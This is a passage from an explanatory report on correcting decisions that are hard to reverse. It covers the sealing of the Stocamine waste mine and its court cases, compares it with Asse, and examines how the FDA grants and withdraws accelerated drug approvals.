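The first lorry of waste left for the Sondershausen mine in Thuringia in November 2014. By the end of 2017, workers had removed about 2,400 tonnes for around €45 million. The removed waste included 24.4 of the store's 25.7 tonnes of mercury, or about 95%, but only 1,825 of its 67,205 packages, or about 3%.

The work was harder than planned. Transport rules required staff to repack every drum, even those in good condition. Miners had to cut away the floors to make room for the machines and reinforce roofs that were splitting and coming loose. Progress became so slow that MDPA, the mining company that runs the site, considered lowering its target for mercury removal from 93% to 63% or even 42%.

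The operation met its original target partly because the records were wrong. Independent experts rechecked the waste with better equipment and found that it contained about 26 tonnes of mercury, not the 50 that Stocamine had estimated, so workers had to move less waste to reach the same percentage. The recheck also found more cadmium than expected and 120 tonnes of pesticide waste that might never have met the site's rules. The operation showed that at least a small part of the waste could be removed, but also that nobody had a reliable inventory.

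Thiébaut and colleagues concluded that the operator had not kept the promise of reversibility. The storage galleries were closing faster than expected, and some had collapsed. Containers had deteriorated, and the exact nature of the waste was uncertain. The operator had broken several conditions of its licence, partly to save money, and state inspections had not prevented this.

### How removal became impossible

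Whether the rest could still be removed depended mainly on how long the work would take. MDPA had estimated 15 years. In 2018 the French geological survey, BRGM, and an international group of experts found that everything except the burnt block could be removed, and the mine sealed and closed, in about eight years. Teams would have to work at three places at once, using methods that MDPA had never tried there, and preparation had to begin by early 2021. BRGM also warned of risks to the workers and of an accident that could make it impossible to seal the mine afterwards.

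In January 2019 the government decided against further removal. Local politicians protested, and a month later the minister ordered another study, which the consultants Antea and Tractebel delivered in September 2020. In the only scenario they thought theoretically possible, which assumed no rockfall or other setback, further work would bring the total removed to 99.9% of the arsenic and 78.1% of the chromium, but only 56.9% of the cadmium. They also found that crews could not remove waste and build the barriers at the same time, or alternate between the two. In January 2021 a new minister again chose to seal the mine.

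BRGM inspected Stocamine again in February 2023 and concluded that the galleries were closing too quickly for the 2018 removal plans, which had assumed a prompt start. The iron lining of the Joseph shaft, one of two ways in, was badly corroded. Experts now expected safe access to end around 2027, but an eight-year project starting in 2023 would have finished in 2031.

Retrieval would take eight years and access would end by 2027, so work had to begin by about 2019, shortly after BRGM reported that removal was feasible. People could still walk through the galleries for years after that, which may have made the option of retrieval look more secure than it was.

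Lawsuits took up more of the remaining time as the salt kept moving. In 2021 an appeal court in Nancy annulled the first permit for permanent storage, granted in 2017, because MDPA had not shown that it had enough money or updated its financial guarantees. In January 2023 another court annulled an order that would have allowed some of the sealing work. The prefect issued a new permit in September 2023. Opponents had delayed the sealing, but none of these rulings required anyone to resume removing the waste.

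### The Strasbourg judgment

Residents, environmental groups, two towns and the regional authority asked the administrative court in Strasbourg to annul the new permit. One group of plaintiffs also asked it to order MDPA to keep every gallery fit for removing the waste, with a penalty of €6.8 million for each quarter of delay. In June 2025 the court rejected all the requests (Tribunal administratif de Strasbourg, 2025).

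The 1997 licence required Stocamine to do the work needed for reversibility, but the court saw no evidence that it had done this regularly and satisfactorily. The judges called this regrettable and described the failures of those responsible as established. However, they held that these failures had no bearing on the case, because they had to judge the permit by the mine's present, degraded condition. They did not need to decide whether the damage came from poor maintenance, as the residents argued, or from the natural movement of the salt, as MDPA argued.

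The two explanations are compatible. Salt creeps in any mine, so the 30 years of reversibility promised in the 1997 licence required regular work against creep. The salt crept faster than expected, which made this work more important. Better maintenance might not have kept the whole store accessible, but it would probably have left more time for a decision.

The residents argued that removal was still feasible, citing the partial removal of 2014 to 2017, which crews had finished without a major incident in galleries already in poor condition. They also proposed using robots. The court replied that one successful partial removal did not show that workers could safely continue, and that existing robots could help with monitoring or exploration but not with an operation this complex. The residents also objected that the French state, which wholly owns MDPA, had granted it the permit through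 the prefect. The judges did not accept that this alone proved bias.

The state's safety case relies on twelve concrete barriers, backfilled galleries and sealed shafts. Water will eventually fill the old mine, and the salt will slowly close in and push some of it upwards as brine. Ineris, the French institute for industrial risks, estimated that about 7 million cubic metres of polluted brine could build up without barriers. With barriers, at most 7,000 cubic metres could escape into the old workings, and only after a thousand years or more. In the worst case the court considered, mercury would exceed the drinking-water limit in a patch of groundwater about 105 metres long and 50 metres wide.

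Ineris also found that handling and transport would cause most of the harm in any removal plan, and that the waste would have similar long-term effects at Sondershausen. The incinerator residues help contain the rest of the waste by making the store more alkaline and binding it together, so removing them could make things worse.

The plaintiffs' best argument was that if Stocamine accepted waste without checking it properly, models of the future brine may start from the wrong list of poisons. The judges agreed that it was still uncertain what the waste was, how toxic the brine would be and when it would rise. They accepted the permit because experts had studied the risk seriously and used pessimistic assumptions. Ineris' *Site de StocaMine* (2025) notes that the institute did many of its studies at MDPA's request. That is a reason for some caution, but several other groups of experts checked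 its work and reached similar conclusions.

By 2025 the case for sealing was strong. If the court had annulled the permit, the waste would probably have stayed in a closing mine without complete barriers, which on Ineris' figures is by far the worst outcome for the groundwater. But the judgment creates a bad incentive, since a company that neglects its duty to keep waste removable can later get permission to leave it there because removal has become too dangerous. Someone else has to penalise the neglect. By the time of the audit report, Alsace Nature, one of the plaintiffs, had filed criminal complaints against MDPA's liquidators.

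The regional authority had asked that, if the waste could not be removed, the sealed store remain reversible for at least 100 years. The court found that keeping access open would substantially weaken the barriers and plugs. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency had warned of the same conflict between retrievability and containment in repository design, and at Stocamine there was no longer time to find a design that avoided it.

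### The sealing works

By November 2025, workers had finished five of the twelve barriers. MDPA's *Commission de suivi de site du 02 juillet 2026* (2026), a presentation to the local monitoring committee, lists eight as complete and barriers 9 and 10 as under way. Crews had also backfilled the burnt block, block 26 and the northern part of block 16. A worker's fall from scaffolding in March 2026 interrupted some of the work for a few weeks. MDPA aims to finish the sealing in 2027, then fill the shafts and demolish the surface buildings, on a schedule running to 2031.

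Monitoring results have so far roughly matched the forecasts, according to MDPA's *Commission de suivi de site du 20 novembre 2025* (2025). Brine was rising by about 1.3 metres a year in one part of the old mine and hardly at all in another. A few years of measurements can't confirm a thousand-year forecast, but they could have revealed an early error.

Three appeals against the Strasbourg judgment were pending in Nancy in November 2025, and no ruling appears to have followed. Every finished barrier reduces what the plaintiffs could gain by winning. After the judgment, left-wing deputies in the Assemblée nationale proposed a fund of about €456 million to remove the waste. The partial removal cost roughly €19,000 a tonne, and at that rate the remaining 42,000 tonnes would cost about €790 million. Bulk residues might be cheaper to move than mercury waste, but the mine is in worse condition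 now. Delay has been expensive too. The Cour des comptes found that winding up MDPA would cost the state about €226 million more than expected in 2014.

### A legal duty compared with a promise

The most dangerous 2,400 tonnes of waste at Stocamine were removed in about three years, while retrieval at Asse has not begun. In that limited sense, the promise of reversibility was useful. Stocamine had known package locations, working shafts and a destination in Germany for the waste. At Asse, BGE must first build a shaft, tunnels and a surface store.

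Asse has an advantage over Stocamine in the decision to act. The law sets the outcome, BGE has to work towards it, and the federal budget pays for keeping the mine open in the meantime. When BGE missed its date, it had to explain why in public, and parliament could question the government about it. At Stocamine the licence required upkeep, but the operator saved money by neglecting it and nobody enforced the requirement. The fire was a clear warning when the store was only three years old, but governments then took 12 years to approve a small removal.

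The two cases also show a weakness in the formula *q* = *d* × *a* × *f* from the start of this text. It multiplies the chances of noticing a fault, deciding to act and succeeding, but leaves out how long each step takes. At Stocamine, each year spent deciding lowered the chance that removal would work. Governments could reasonably have wanted more evidence before sending miners into unstable galleries, and some of the later studies improved the plans. But waiting preserved the option of removing the waste only if someone maintained the galleries in the meantime, and the court found no sign that the operator had done so properly.

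Asse could end the same way despite the legal duty to retrieve its waste. The German act sets no date for retrieval, so BGE can keep postponing it without formally giving up. If the brine became uncontrollable in the 2030s, BGE would have to stop and flood the mine, leaving most or all of the drums there. The chance to retrieve them would then be lost even though everyone responsible had supported doing so. The first real test comes in autumn 2027, when BGE is due to ask Lower Saxony for permission to retrieve the intermediate-level waste.

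## How drugs are approved in phases and on condition of later proof

Operators at Asse and Stocamine put thousands of tonnes of waste underground before they knew how the salt and brine would behave. Medicines regulators, by contrast, try to learn how a drug affects a few people before they expose many to it. For serious illnesses, however, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes lets a company sell a drug before the evidence is complete, on condition that the company supplies the rest later.

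### Trial phases as stages of exposure

A company normally tests a new drug on people in three phases before selling it. By the FDA's usual figures, phase 1 involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and is mainly meant to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in about 300 to 3,000 patients.

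After each phase the company decides whether to go on, and the FDA can halt a trial it considers unsafe. The agency roughly estimates that 70% of drugs pass phase 1, a third of those pass phase 2, and 25–30% of the remainder pass phase 3. At those rates, six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 pass all three.

Testing a drug on a small group limits the harm it can do, but also how much researchers can learn. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000. A trial of 100 patients has about a 10% chance of including at least one case. The chance rises to 26% with 300 patients and 95% with 3,000. Each larger phase therefore increases *d*, the chance of noticing a fault, by exposing more people to the drug.

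### Accelerated approval step by step

Accelerated approval lets a drug go on sale before it has completed this sequence. The FDA created it by regulation in 1992, in response to the AIDS epidemic, and Congress wrote it into law in 2012. Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, describe how it works. (All of them worked for the drug company Amgen.) The main steps are:

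1. The company develops a drug for a serious or life-threatening illness, usually one that existing treatments do not handle well.
2. It shows that the drug improves a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for longer or better life. The FDA must consider the surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit.
3. The FDA approves the drug for a particular use, known as an indication, and sets dates for the remaining research. The company can start selling the drug.
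4. The company runs a confirmatory trial, or finishes one it has already begun, to find out whether the drug really helps patients.
5. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a full one. If it fails, or the company delays unreasonably, the FDA can ask the company to withdraw the indication, and can start formal proceedings if the company refuses.

The FDA still grants accelerated approvals regularly. In December 2026, The Cancer Letter's *FDA grants an accelerated approval to neladalkib for ALK+ NSCLC* (2026) reported one for a lung cancer drug in patients who had already had other treatment.

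Withdrawing an approval is physically simpler than emptying a mine. Patients can fall back on whatever treatment they had before, and a drug that loses one indication can stay on sale for others. But withdrawal does not help people the drug has already harmed or those who took it instead of something better.

The evidence at the time of approval is often thin. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, examined 133 cancer indications from 1992 to 2022 that had since been converted to regular approval or withdrawn. The main trials behind these approvals had a median of 130 patients. Of these trials, 68% had no comparison group and 84% relied on the response rate, roughly the share of patients whose tumours shrank. For 32 indications from 2009 to 2018, *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials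 for Therapeutic Agents* gives medians of 164 patients in the trials before approval and 520 in the confirmatory trials.

People who take the drug in the meantime are in some ways less protected than those in the trial. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, point out that a safety monitoring board watches a trial's interim results and can stop it. Patients who get the same drug through their insurance have no such board. (Their paper, published in April 2026, comes from the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, or ICER, a US organisation that assesses the value of treatments.)

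### How a drug can improve a surrogate without helping patients

For a surrogate to be reliable, changing it has to change the outcome that matters; correlation between the two is not enough. A body of evidence shows that lowering LDL cholesterol reduces heart attacks and strokes, and the FDA accepts it as a surrogate for ordinary approvals. Accelerated approval allows surrogates without such evidence.

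In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with an advanced cancer, 400 would die within a year on existing treatment. A new drug shrinks the tumours of 300 of the 1,000, which prevents 30 deaths, but its side effects cause 40. The response rate is an impressive 30%, yet 410 patients die instead of 400. In a trial of 130 patients, about 53 would be expected to die with the drug and 52 without it, a difference too small to detect even with a comparison group.

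Similarly, the FDA granted bevacizumab (Avastin) accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because the drug delayed tumour growth. Later trials found no gain in survival, which Kaltenboeck and colleagues link to deaths caused by the treatment.

A drug can also fail because the surrogate has less influence on the disease than researchers believed. Companies have run large trials of eight antibodies against amyloid plaque in people with Alzheimer's disease. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the antibodies cleared the plaque well, but only two showed any sign of slowing mental decline. The FDA approved voxelotor (Oxbryta), a sickle cell drug, in 2019 because it raised haemoglobin levels. Later data linked it to more of the disease's painful crises and a higher risk of death, and Pfizer withdrew it in 2024. Haemoglobin tests could not have revealed these risks because they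 measured only the expected benefit.

The size of the change matters too. Eteplirsen (Exondys 51), a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, makes the body produce a shortened form of a missing muscle protein. Key FDA staff thought patients would need at least 10% of the normal level for a benefit to be reasonably likely. Patients in the trials had less than 1%, but the FDA approved the drug in 2016.

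### The rules of 1992 and the reform of 2022

The original regulations already allowed the FDA to withdraw a drug if its maker did not pursue the confirmatory trial with due diligence, according to FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025). But the deadlines could be changed. At the end of 2021, 30 approvals had been waiting for confirmation for more than 3.2 years. Beakes-Read and colleagues classed 22 of these as on time, but 12 of the 22 were meeting revised dates, which the FDA did not routinely publish. Some of the revisions had good reasons, such as the pandemic. Still, a deadline is a poor trigger for withdrawing a drug if the company and the regulator can change it without outsiders knowing.

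The FDA's approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (Aduhelm) in June 2021 brought matters to a head. Its advisory committee had voted against full approval, so the agency granted accelerated approval on the basis of plaque clearance. Three committee members resigned. In late 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which made several changes:

- The FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards.
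- Companies must report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year.
- The FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw an approval. The first company to contest a withdrawal under it lost its approval in seven months, whereas the longest earlier dispute took 30.
- A council inside the FDA coordinates the use of accelerated approval.

The law lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before accelerated approval "as appropriate" (AgencyIQ, *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*). In draft guidance of January 2025, the agency wrote that it "generally intends" to do so (Gibson Dunn, *FDA to require confirmatory trials be underway prior to accelerated approval*, 2025). A trial counts as under way if it has a realistic completion date, is making progress and has started enrolling patients. The final guidance had not appeared as of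 May 2026 (Anbil, *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24*, 2026).

The FDA has already made an exception. In September 2025 it granted accelerated approval to elamipretide (Forzinity) for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. The company did not have to start enrolling patients in its confirmatory trial until early 2026. It had planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval, so a strict rule might have prevented both the sale and the trial. That justification is reasonable, but many small companies working on rare diseases could make the same argument.

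The inspector general of the US health department also examined whether other approvals shared aducanumab's problems. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* reviewed 24 drugs and raised concerns about three. Axios' *IG raises concern FDA accelerated approvals* (2025) identifies them as aducanumab, eteplirsen and Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth. In all three cases, the FDA overrode concerns from its own reviewers, its advisory committee or both. For two, it relied partly on analyses that the company had not planned in advance, which makes a chance result easier to mistake for a real one. Two of the three are now off the market, and the confirmatory trial for eteplirsen is late.

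Three out of 24 does not suggest that the whole programme is unsound. But the inspector general recommended that the FDA specify when it must consult the new council, and the agency refused. The inspector general closed the recommendation in May 2026 with no action taken. The council met three times in 2025 and discussed recent approvals each time, according to FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025*. A requirement to consult it would matter most when senior officials want to overrule their reviewers, which is also when they are least likely to ask for another opinion.

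### When permission expires by default

The European Union's conditional marketing authorisation also lets patients have a drug before the evidence is complete, but it lasts only one year. At least six months before it expires, the company must apply for renewal and report on the studies it still owes. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) then reassesses the drug's benefits and risks, and the European Commission decides whether to renew the authorisation. An American accelerated approval continues until the company gives it up or the FDA completes a withdrawal.

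A company in Europe loses its permission if it doesn't apply for renewal each year, while in the United States sales continue unless the regulator acts. Yearly renewal should therefore raise *a*, the chance that someone decides to act, because officials have to make a decision even when none wants to start a dispute. It also gives the company a strong reason to hand over its data. FDORA's 180-day reports give the FDA information more often, but don't require it to make a decision.

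In practice the difference is smaller, because a company that applies on time keeps its authorisation until the Commission decides. The EMA's committee first recommended against renewing ataluren (Translarna), another Duchenne drug, in September 2023, but the authorisation did not end until March 2025, after re-examinations and a request from the Commission to reconsider. The expiry date therefore works less well against a company that keeps contesting the recommendation than against one that neglects its duties.

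Renewal can also become a formality. Stocamine's licence had a time limit too, until parliament made it easier to extend indefinitely. A strict expiry rule can also do harm, since a small company that missed a deadline could lose permission to sell a drug that works. Anbil writes that the EMA restricted some ovarian cancer drugs sooner than the FDA did. This fits the idea that the default matters, but the agencies differ in many other ways, and a few drugs are not enough to show which difference was responsible.

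### How many approvals are confirmed

*Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (Ronnebaum, 2026), from the consultancy Precision AQ, is the most recent count covering many diseases. It leaves out vaccines, blood products, gene and cell therapies, and repeat versions of the same drug. The table compares it with two earlier studies.

| Study | Sample | Converted | Withdrawn | Pending | Median time to full approval |
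| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beakes-Read and colleagues | 278 approvals for all diseases, December 1992 to December 2021 | 50% | 12% | 38% | 3.2 years |
| Tibau and colleagues | 167 cancer indications from 1992 to 2022, followed to August 2024 | 61% | 19% | 20% | 3.1 years |
| Ronnebaum | 291 approvals, 1992 to 2025 | 60% | 14% | 26% | 3.8 years for 1992–2014, 2.8 years for 2015–2025 |

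Including pending cases makes the withdrawal rate look low. Among approvals with a final outcome, 19% were withdrawn in the first and third samples and 23% in the second. For cancer drugs, BioCentury's *FDA’s April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026) reports 124 conversions and 31 withdrawals, a withdrawal rate of 20%.

The eventual failure rate may be higher still, because weaker drugs tend to take longer to reach full approval. Among the 102 cancer indications that the FDA had converted to full approval, those whose first trial showed only a low benefit took a median of 3.8 years, compared with 2.4 years for the rest (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*).

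The apparent gain in speed since 2015 is probably exaggerated, because a drug approved in 2023 can count as converted by 2025 only if confirmation was quick, while slower ones are still pending. Ronnebaum also reports that, for approvals from 2021 to 2025, companies expect to finish the outstanding trials a median of 47.4 months after approval, slightly longer than the 45.9 months it took to convert the approvals of 1992–2014.

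The evidence for starting the confirmatory trial early is better. In the study of 102 conversions, indications with a trial already running at approval took a median of 2.8 years to convert to regular approval, and the others took 5.6. Among withdrawn indications, the median times to withdrawal were 3.8 and 7.3 years. Companies may start trials sooner when they have more confidence in a drug, which would explain some of the gap among converted indications. That explanation is less convincing for withdrawn indications, where the gap is larger.

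Conversion to full approval does not always mean that patients live longer. Only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials showed a survival benefit. Of the 35 that reported on quality of life, 14 showed an improvement. Some trials may have missed a real effect on survival, because patients in the comparison group could switch to the new drug when their cancer progressed. In 2024, the FDA gave full approval to Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, even though its confirmatory trial had missed its main goal. The percentages in the table therefore record the FDA's decisions, which do not always show that a drug helps patients.

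### The case for early access and the case against it

Waiting for more evidence can be irreversible for a patient in a way that delaying the clearing of a forest is not, because a patient with an aggressive cancer may die before the phase 3 results arrive. Early HIV drugs and the leukaemia drug imatinib reached patients through accelerated approval, and Merck estimates that this route made the cancer drug pembrolizumab available about three years sooner.

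Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, had early access to drugs for 90 cancer indications that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020. These patients gained about 76,000 years of life, an average of five months each, but three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain. Fewer than half of the patients received a drug with a proven survival benefit, and 17% received one for an indication that later lost its approval. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained.

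These figures are approximate because they come from a model that extrapolates survival from trial results. They support accelerated approval as a whole better than a typical approval, because three drugs account for most of the benefit and nobody can be sure beforehand which drugs those will be. Beakes-Read and colleagues argue on similar grounds that drugs which fail to confirm a benefit are an expected result of faster approval and do not show that the programme has failed. That argument is fair if those drugs come off the market promptly.

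Once a drug is on sale, it is harder to find out whether it works, because patients who can get it from their own doctor are less willing to join a trial that might assign them to the comparison group. Pralatrexate (Folotyn), for a rare lymphoma, received accelerated approval in 2009 with no confirmatory trial under way. Enrolment became increasingly difficult as doctors came to use the drug as part of standard treatment. The company also had not settled on a dose for use in combination with other drugs, and another company took over the product in 2019. The new trial is due to finish in 2030, 21 years after approval.

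This is a small-scale example of the entrenchment Collingridge described, and here it lowers *d* as well as making correction harder. Delay can also be profitable. Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, spent over $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs whose confirmatory trials were behind their original schedule. At least one insurer has responded by refusing to cover any drug for the first 18 months after accelerated approval. This protects the insurer from paying for drugs that fail, but it denies its members early access.

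Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed 15 people from drug companies, insurers, patient groups and other organisations. Insurers welcomed the rule on early trials. Most manufacturers did too, because it lets them enrol patients before the drug goes on sale. Fifteen interviews are only slight evidence about the rule's results. The ICER paper also proposes that the FDA publish, before a confirmatory trial's results come out, how much improvement it expects patients to see and by when. Officials who later wanted to keep a failed drug on sale would have to explain why they had changed their minds.

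## Withdrawing accelerated approvals after confirmatory trials fail

Because an accelerated approval does not expire by default, a drug can stay on sale for months or years after its confirmatory trial fails.

### From the trial result to the last prescription

The company and the FDA first negotiate in private. Usually the company then asks the FDA to withdraw the approval and waives its right to object. Gaffney (2024), in *Accelerated Removal*, lists 15 drugs whose makers agreed to a withdrawal between 2011 and March 2024, and three whose makers fought one.

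If the two sides disagree, the FDA can put the question to an advisory committee of outside experts, whose vote is not binding. If the company still refuses, the FDA's drug centre formally proposes the withdrawal. Before the 2022 reform, the company could then demand a public hearing, even if a committee had already voted against the drug. Now it can appeal in writing and meet the commissioner or the commissioner's appointee. It can demand a committee meeting only if no committee has yet advised on the question. The FDA must also invite public comments and answer them. Gaffney notes that the law sets no deadline for any of these stages.

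When a drug loses approval for only one of its uses, the company removes that use from the label and stops promoting it, but pharmacies still stock the drug. American doctors can legally prescribe it "off-label" for the use the FDA no longer approves, though insurers may refuse to pay.

Withdrawing a drug's approval entirely leaves much less room for continued use. When the FDA withdrew Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, its generic copies lost their approval on the same day. Nobody could lawfully ship Makena or the generics between states, though the FDA acknowledged that some stock had already been shipped.

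### Avastin for breast cancer

Avastin received accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in February 2008. In the trial that supported the approval, women who took it with the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel went about five and a half months longer before their cancer grew. In two later trials, which paired Avastin with other chemotherapy, the gain was about one to three months. Women on Avastin did not live significantly longer in any of the three trials.

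The manufacturer, Genentech, submitted the later trials to the FDA in November 2009. An advisory committee voted 12 to 1 against the indication in July 2010, and in December the FDA announced that it would seek withdrawal. Genentech demanded a hearing, which took place in June 2011.

Women whose cancer had stayed stable for years on Avastin told the hearing that the drug was keeping them alive. Genentech argued that Avastin might work best with paclitaxel, and offered to run a new trial of that combination while the approval continued. The FDA's drug centre replied that the benefit was too small to justify the risks, which included severe bleeding, heart failure and holes in the gut. Nobody could tell in advance which women would do well. All six advisers sided with the drug centre. The commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, ended the approval on 18 November 2011, the date also given in *Withdrawn*,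 the FDA's list of withdrawn cancer approvals.

The patients' testimony could not show that Avastin worked, because some women with advanced breast cancer live for years on chemotherapy alone, and women who had died on the drug could not testify. Genentech had a better argument, because nobody had repeated the original trial of Avastin with paclitaxel, and the European Medicines Agency kept its approval of that combination after reviewing much the same evidence. But accepting Genentech's offer would have allowed several more years of sales based on one trial.

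Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers, and Medicare announced no immediate change to its coverage of the drug for breast cancer, so some women could continue treatment. Kaltenboeck and colleagues' interviewees often cited Avastin as a case where accelerated approval had worked as intended, although the appeal kept the breast cancer approval in place for about a year.

### Makena for preterm birth

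The FDA approved Makena in February 2011 for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. In the original trial of 463 women, about 37% of those on the drug delivered before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. In the confirmatory trial of 1,708 participants, 11.0% of those on Makena delivered before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo. *Makena Withdrawal* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the drug had earned more than $1 billion by the time these results came out in March 2019.

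In October 2019, all 16 members of an advisory committee agreed that the trial had not confirmed a benefit from Makena, but only nine voted to withdraw it. The other seven preferred to leave it on sale while the company ran another trial.

The drug's makers, first AMAG and then Covis, argued that the trial had tested the wrong women. Most participants lived in Russia and Ukraine and had a lower risk of preterm birth than those in the original trial. Few high-risk American women had joined, because their doctors already recommended Makena. Supporters added that preterm birth affects Black women disproportionately and that no other approved drug could prevent it. Covis also asked to keep the approval for a narrower, high-risk group if it could not keep the full approval.

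The FDA's drug centre replied that it could find no group of women who had benefited, including the Americans in the trial. Robert Califf, then the commissioner, called the lack of an effective treatment tragic, but said an approved drug must have benefits that outweigh its risks. The company's complaint had some merit, because a trial in low-risk women can miss a benefit in women at higher risk. But the trial had enrolled low-risk women partly because Makena was already on the market, and the longer a drug stays on sale, the more easily its maker can make this argument.

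The drug centre proposed withdrawal on 5 October 2020, and Covis asked for a hearing nine days later. The FDA granted the request in August 2021 and held the hearing in October 2022. Some of this delay was due to the pandemic, because some of the same officials were working on the pandemic response. The advisers now voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and the approval ended on 6 April 2023. Sales continued throughout the process, which by Gaffney's count took 914 days from the proposal, more than four times as long as the FDA's 207-day review before approving the drug.

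### Cancer approvals that outlived their trials

By late 2020, several cancer drugs still had indications that their confirmatory trials had failed to support. People in the industry call these "dangling" approvals. They can arise when the FDA accepts a second trial in place of the failed one. *Industry-wide accelerated approval review yields four withdrawals* (Mezher, 2021) gives the example of Tecentriq for previously treated bladder cancer. The drug missed its survival goal in 2017, and the FDA let its maker, Roche, rely on another trial that was still running.

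The FDA's cancer centre then reviewed all such approvals. Between December 2020 and March 2021, four companies each withdrew an indication. Roche withdrew the bladder cancer indication. Bristol Myers Squibb withdrew Opdivo's indication for small-cell lung cancer, two years after both of its trials had failed. Merck and AstraZeneca withdrew indications whose trials had failed in early 2020.

Citeline's *Oncology Accelerated Approval Withdrawals* reported that six more indications would go to an advisory committee in April 2021. The committee met for three days and voted on each indication separately.

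| Drug and use | Votes to keep | Votes to remove | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tecentriq, triple-negative breast cancer | 7 | 2 | Removed October 2021 |
| Tecentriq, bladder cancer in patients who cannot take cisplatin | 10 | 1 | Removed December 2022 |
| Keytruda, bladder cancer in patients who cannot take cisplatin | 5 | 3 | Full approval for a narrower group |
| Keytruda, liver cancer | 8 | 0 | Full approval for a narrower group |
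| Keytruda, stomach cancer | 2 | 6 | Removed February 2022 |
| Opdivo, liver cancer | 4 | 5 | Removed July 2021 |

The committee wanted to keep four of the six indications, but only two stayed approved. Roche gave up the breast cancer indication after Keytruda won full approval for the same disease, which gave patients a better-proven alternative. It gave up the bladder cancer indication after another trial failed to show longer survival. Several advisers had been willing to wait for further trials, and those trials supplied the missing evidence for Keytruda in liver cancer. A rule that removed every indication as soon as one trial failed would have ended that use.

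Citeline's *Two Years In US Accelerated Approval Withdrawals* counts 20 indications that companies voluntarily withdrew in the two years from December 2020, most of them because of the review. The FDA's cancer list has six withdrawals before 2020, all between 2011 and 2013, and 25 from 2020 to 2024. Some of this increase was inevitable, because the FDA had approved many immunotherapy drugs a few years earlier and their trial results were now arriving. But most of the first withdrawals involved trials that had failed at least a year earlier. The rules had existed since 1992; the change was that senior officials were now asking about these trials.

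Some withdrawals happened without a failed trial. Secura Bio withdrew one indication for Copiktra and one for Farydak because it considered the required trials infeasible, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Secura Bio Withdraws U.S. Oncology Indications for Copiktra, Farydak* (2021).

### Pepaxto and the first use of the 2022 procedure

Oncopeptides, a Swedish firm, was the third company to fight a withdrawal. The FDA approved its drug Pepaxto in February 2021 for patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, who had tried at least four other treatments. Within three months, results from the confirmatory trial showed that patients on Pepaxto had a higher risk of death than those on the comparison treatment.

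Oncopeptides announced in October 2021 that it would withdraw the drug, then changed its mind a few months later. In September 2022 an advisory committee voted 14 to 2 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks. The FDA proposed withdrawal in July 2023, and Peter Marks, a senior official who had played no part in the original review, rejected the company's appeal in February 2024. *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024) describes the case as the first use of the faster procedure and the third forced withdrawal, after Avastin and Makena.

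Withdrawing Pepaxto took 232 days from proposal to decision, a quarter of the time for Makena. This comparison overstates how much the new law sped up withdrawals, because Pepaxto was an easier case. The drug appeared to shorten lives, whereas FDA reviewers had few safety concerns about Makena. Oncopeptides had already stopped selling Pepaxto, and the proposal received only four public comments. Even so, the process took more than 60 meetings, according to Pink Sheet's *New Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Process More Streamlined, Marks Says*.

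The procedure also begins only when the FDA formally proposes withdrawal, which for Pepaxto was 26 months after the trial results. A company can still sell its drug throughout the appeal, so if the drug is profitable, the company has a reason to contest the withdrawal even if it expects to lose.

### Withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

No company formally contested any of the six most recent withdrawals. The first three dates in the table come from FDA's *Withdrawn* list for diseases other than cancer.

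| Drug | Use that lost approval | Date | Uses that remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ocaliva | Primary biliary cholangitis, a liver disease | 24 November 2025 | None |
| Andexxa | Reversing two blood thinners during dangerous bleeding | 23 December 2025 | None |
| Elevidys | Duchenne muscular dystrophy in patients who cannot walk | 12 January 2026 | Patients who can walk |
| Xpovio | A type of lymphoma | 30 April 2026 | Multiple myeloma |
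| Tazverik | A rare sarcoma and a type of lymphoma | 22 June 2026 | None |
| Zepzelca | Previously treated small-cell lung cancer | 30 September 2026 | Maintenance treatment with Tecentriq |

Zepzelca shows how quickly the process can move when the result is clear and the company cooperates. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that in the drug's confirmatory trial of 724 participants, median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months on older chemotherapy. The company, Jazz, announced the results on 12 June 2026, and the FDA withdrew the indication 110 days later. It had been on the label for more than six years.

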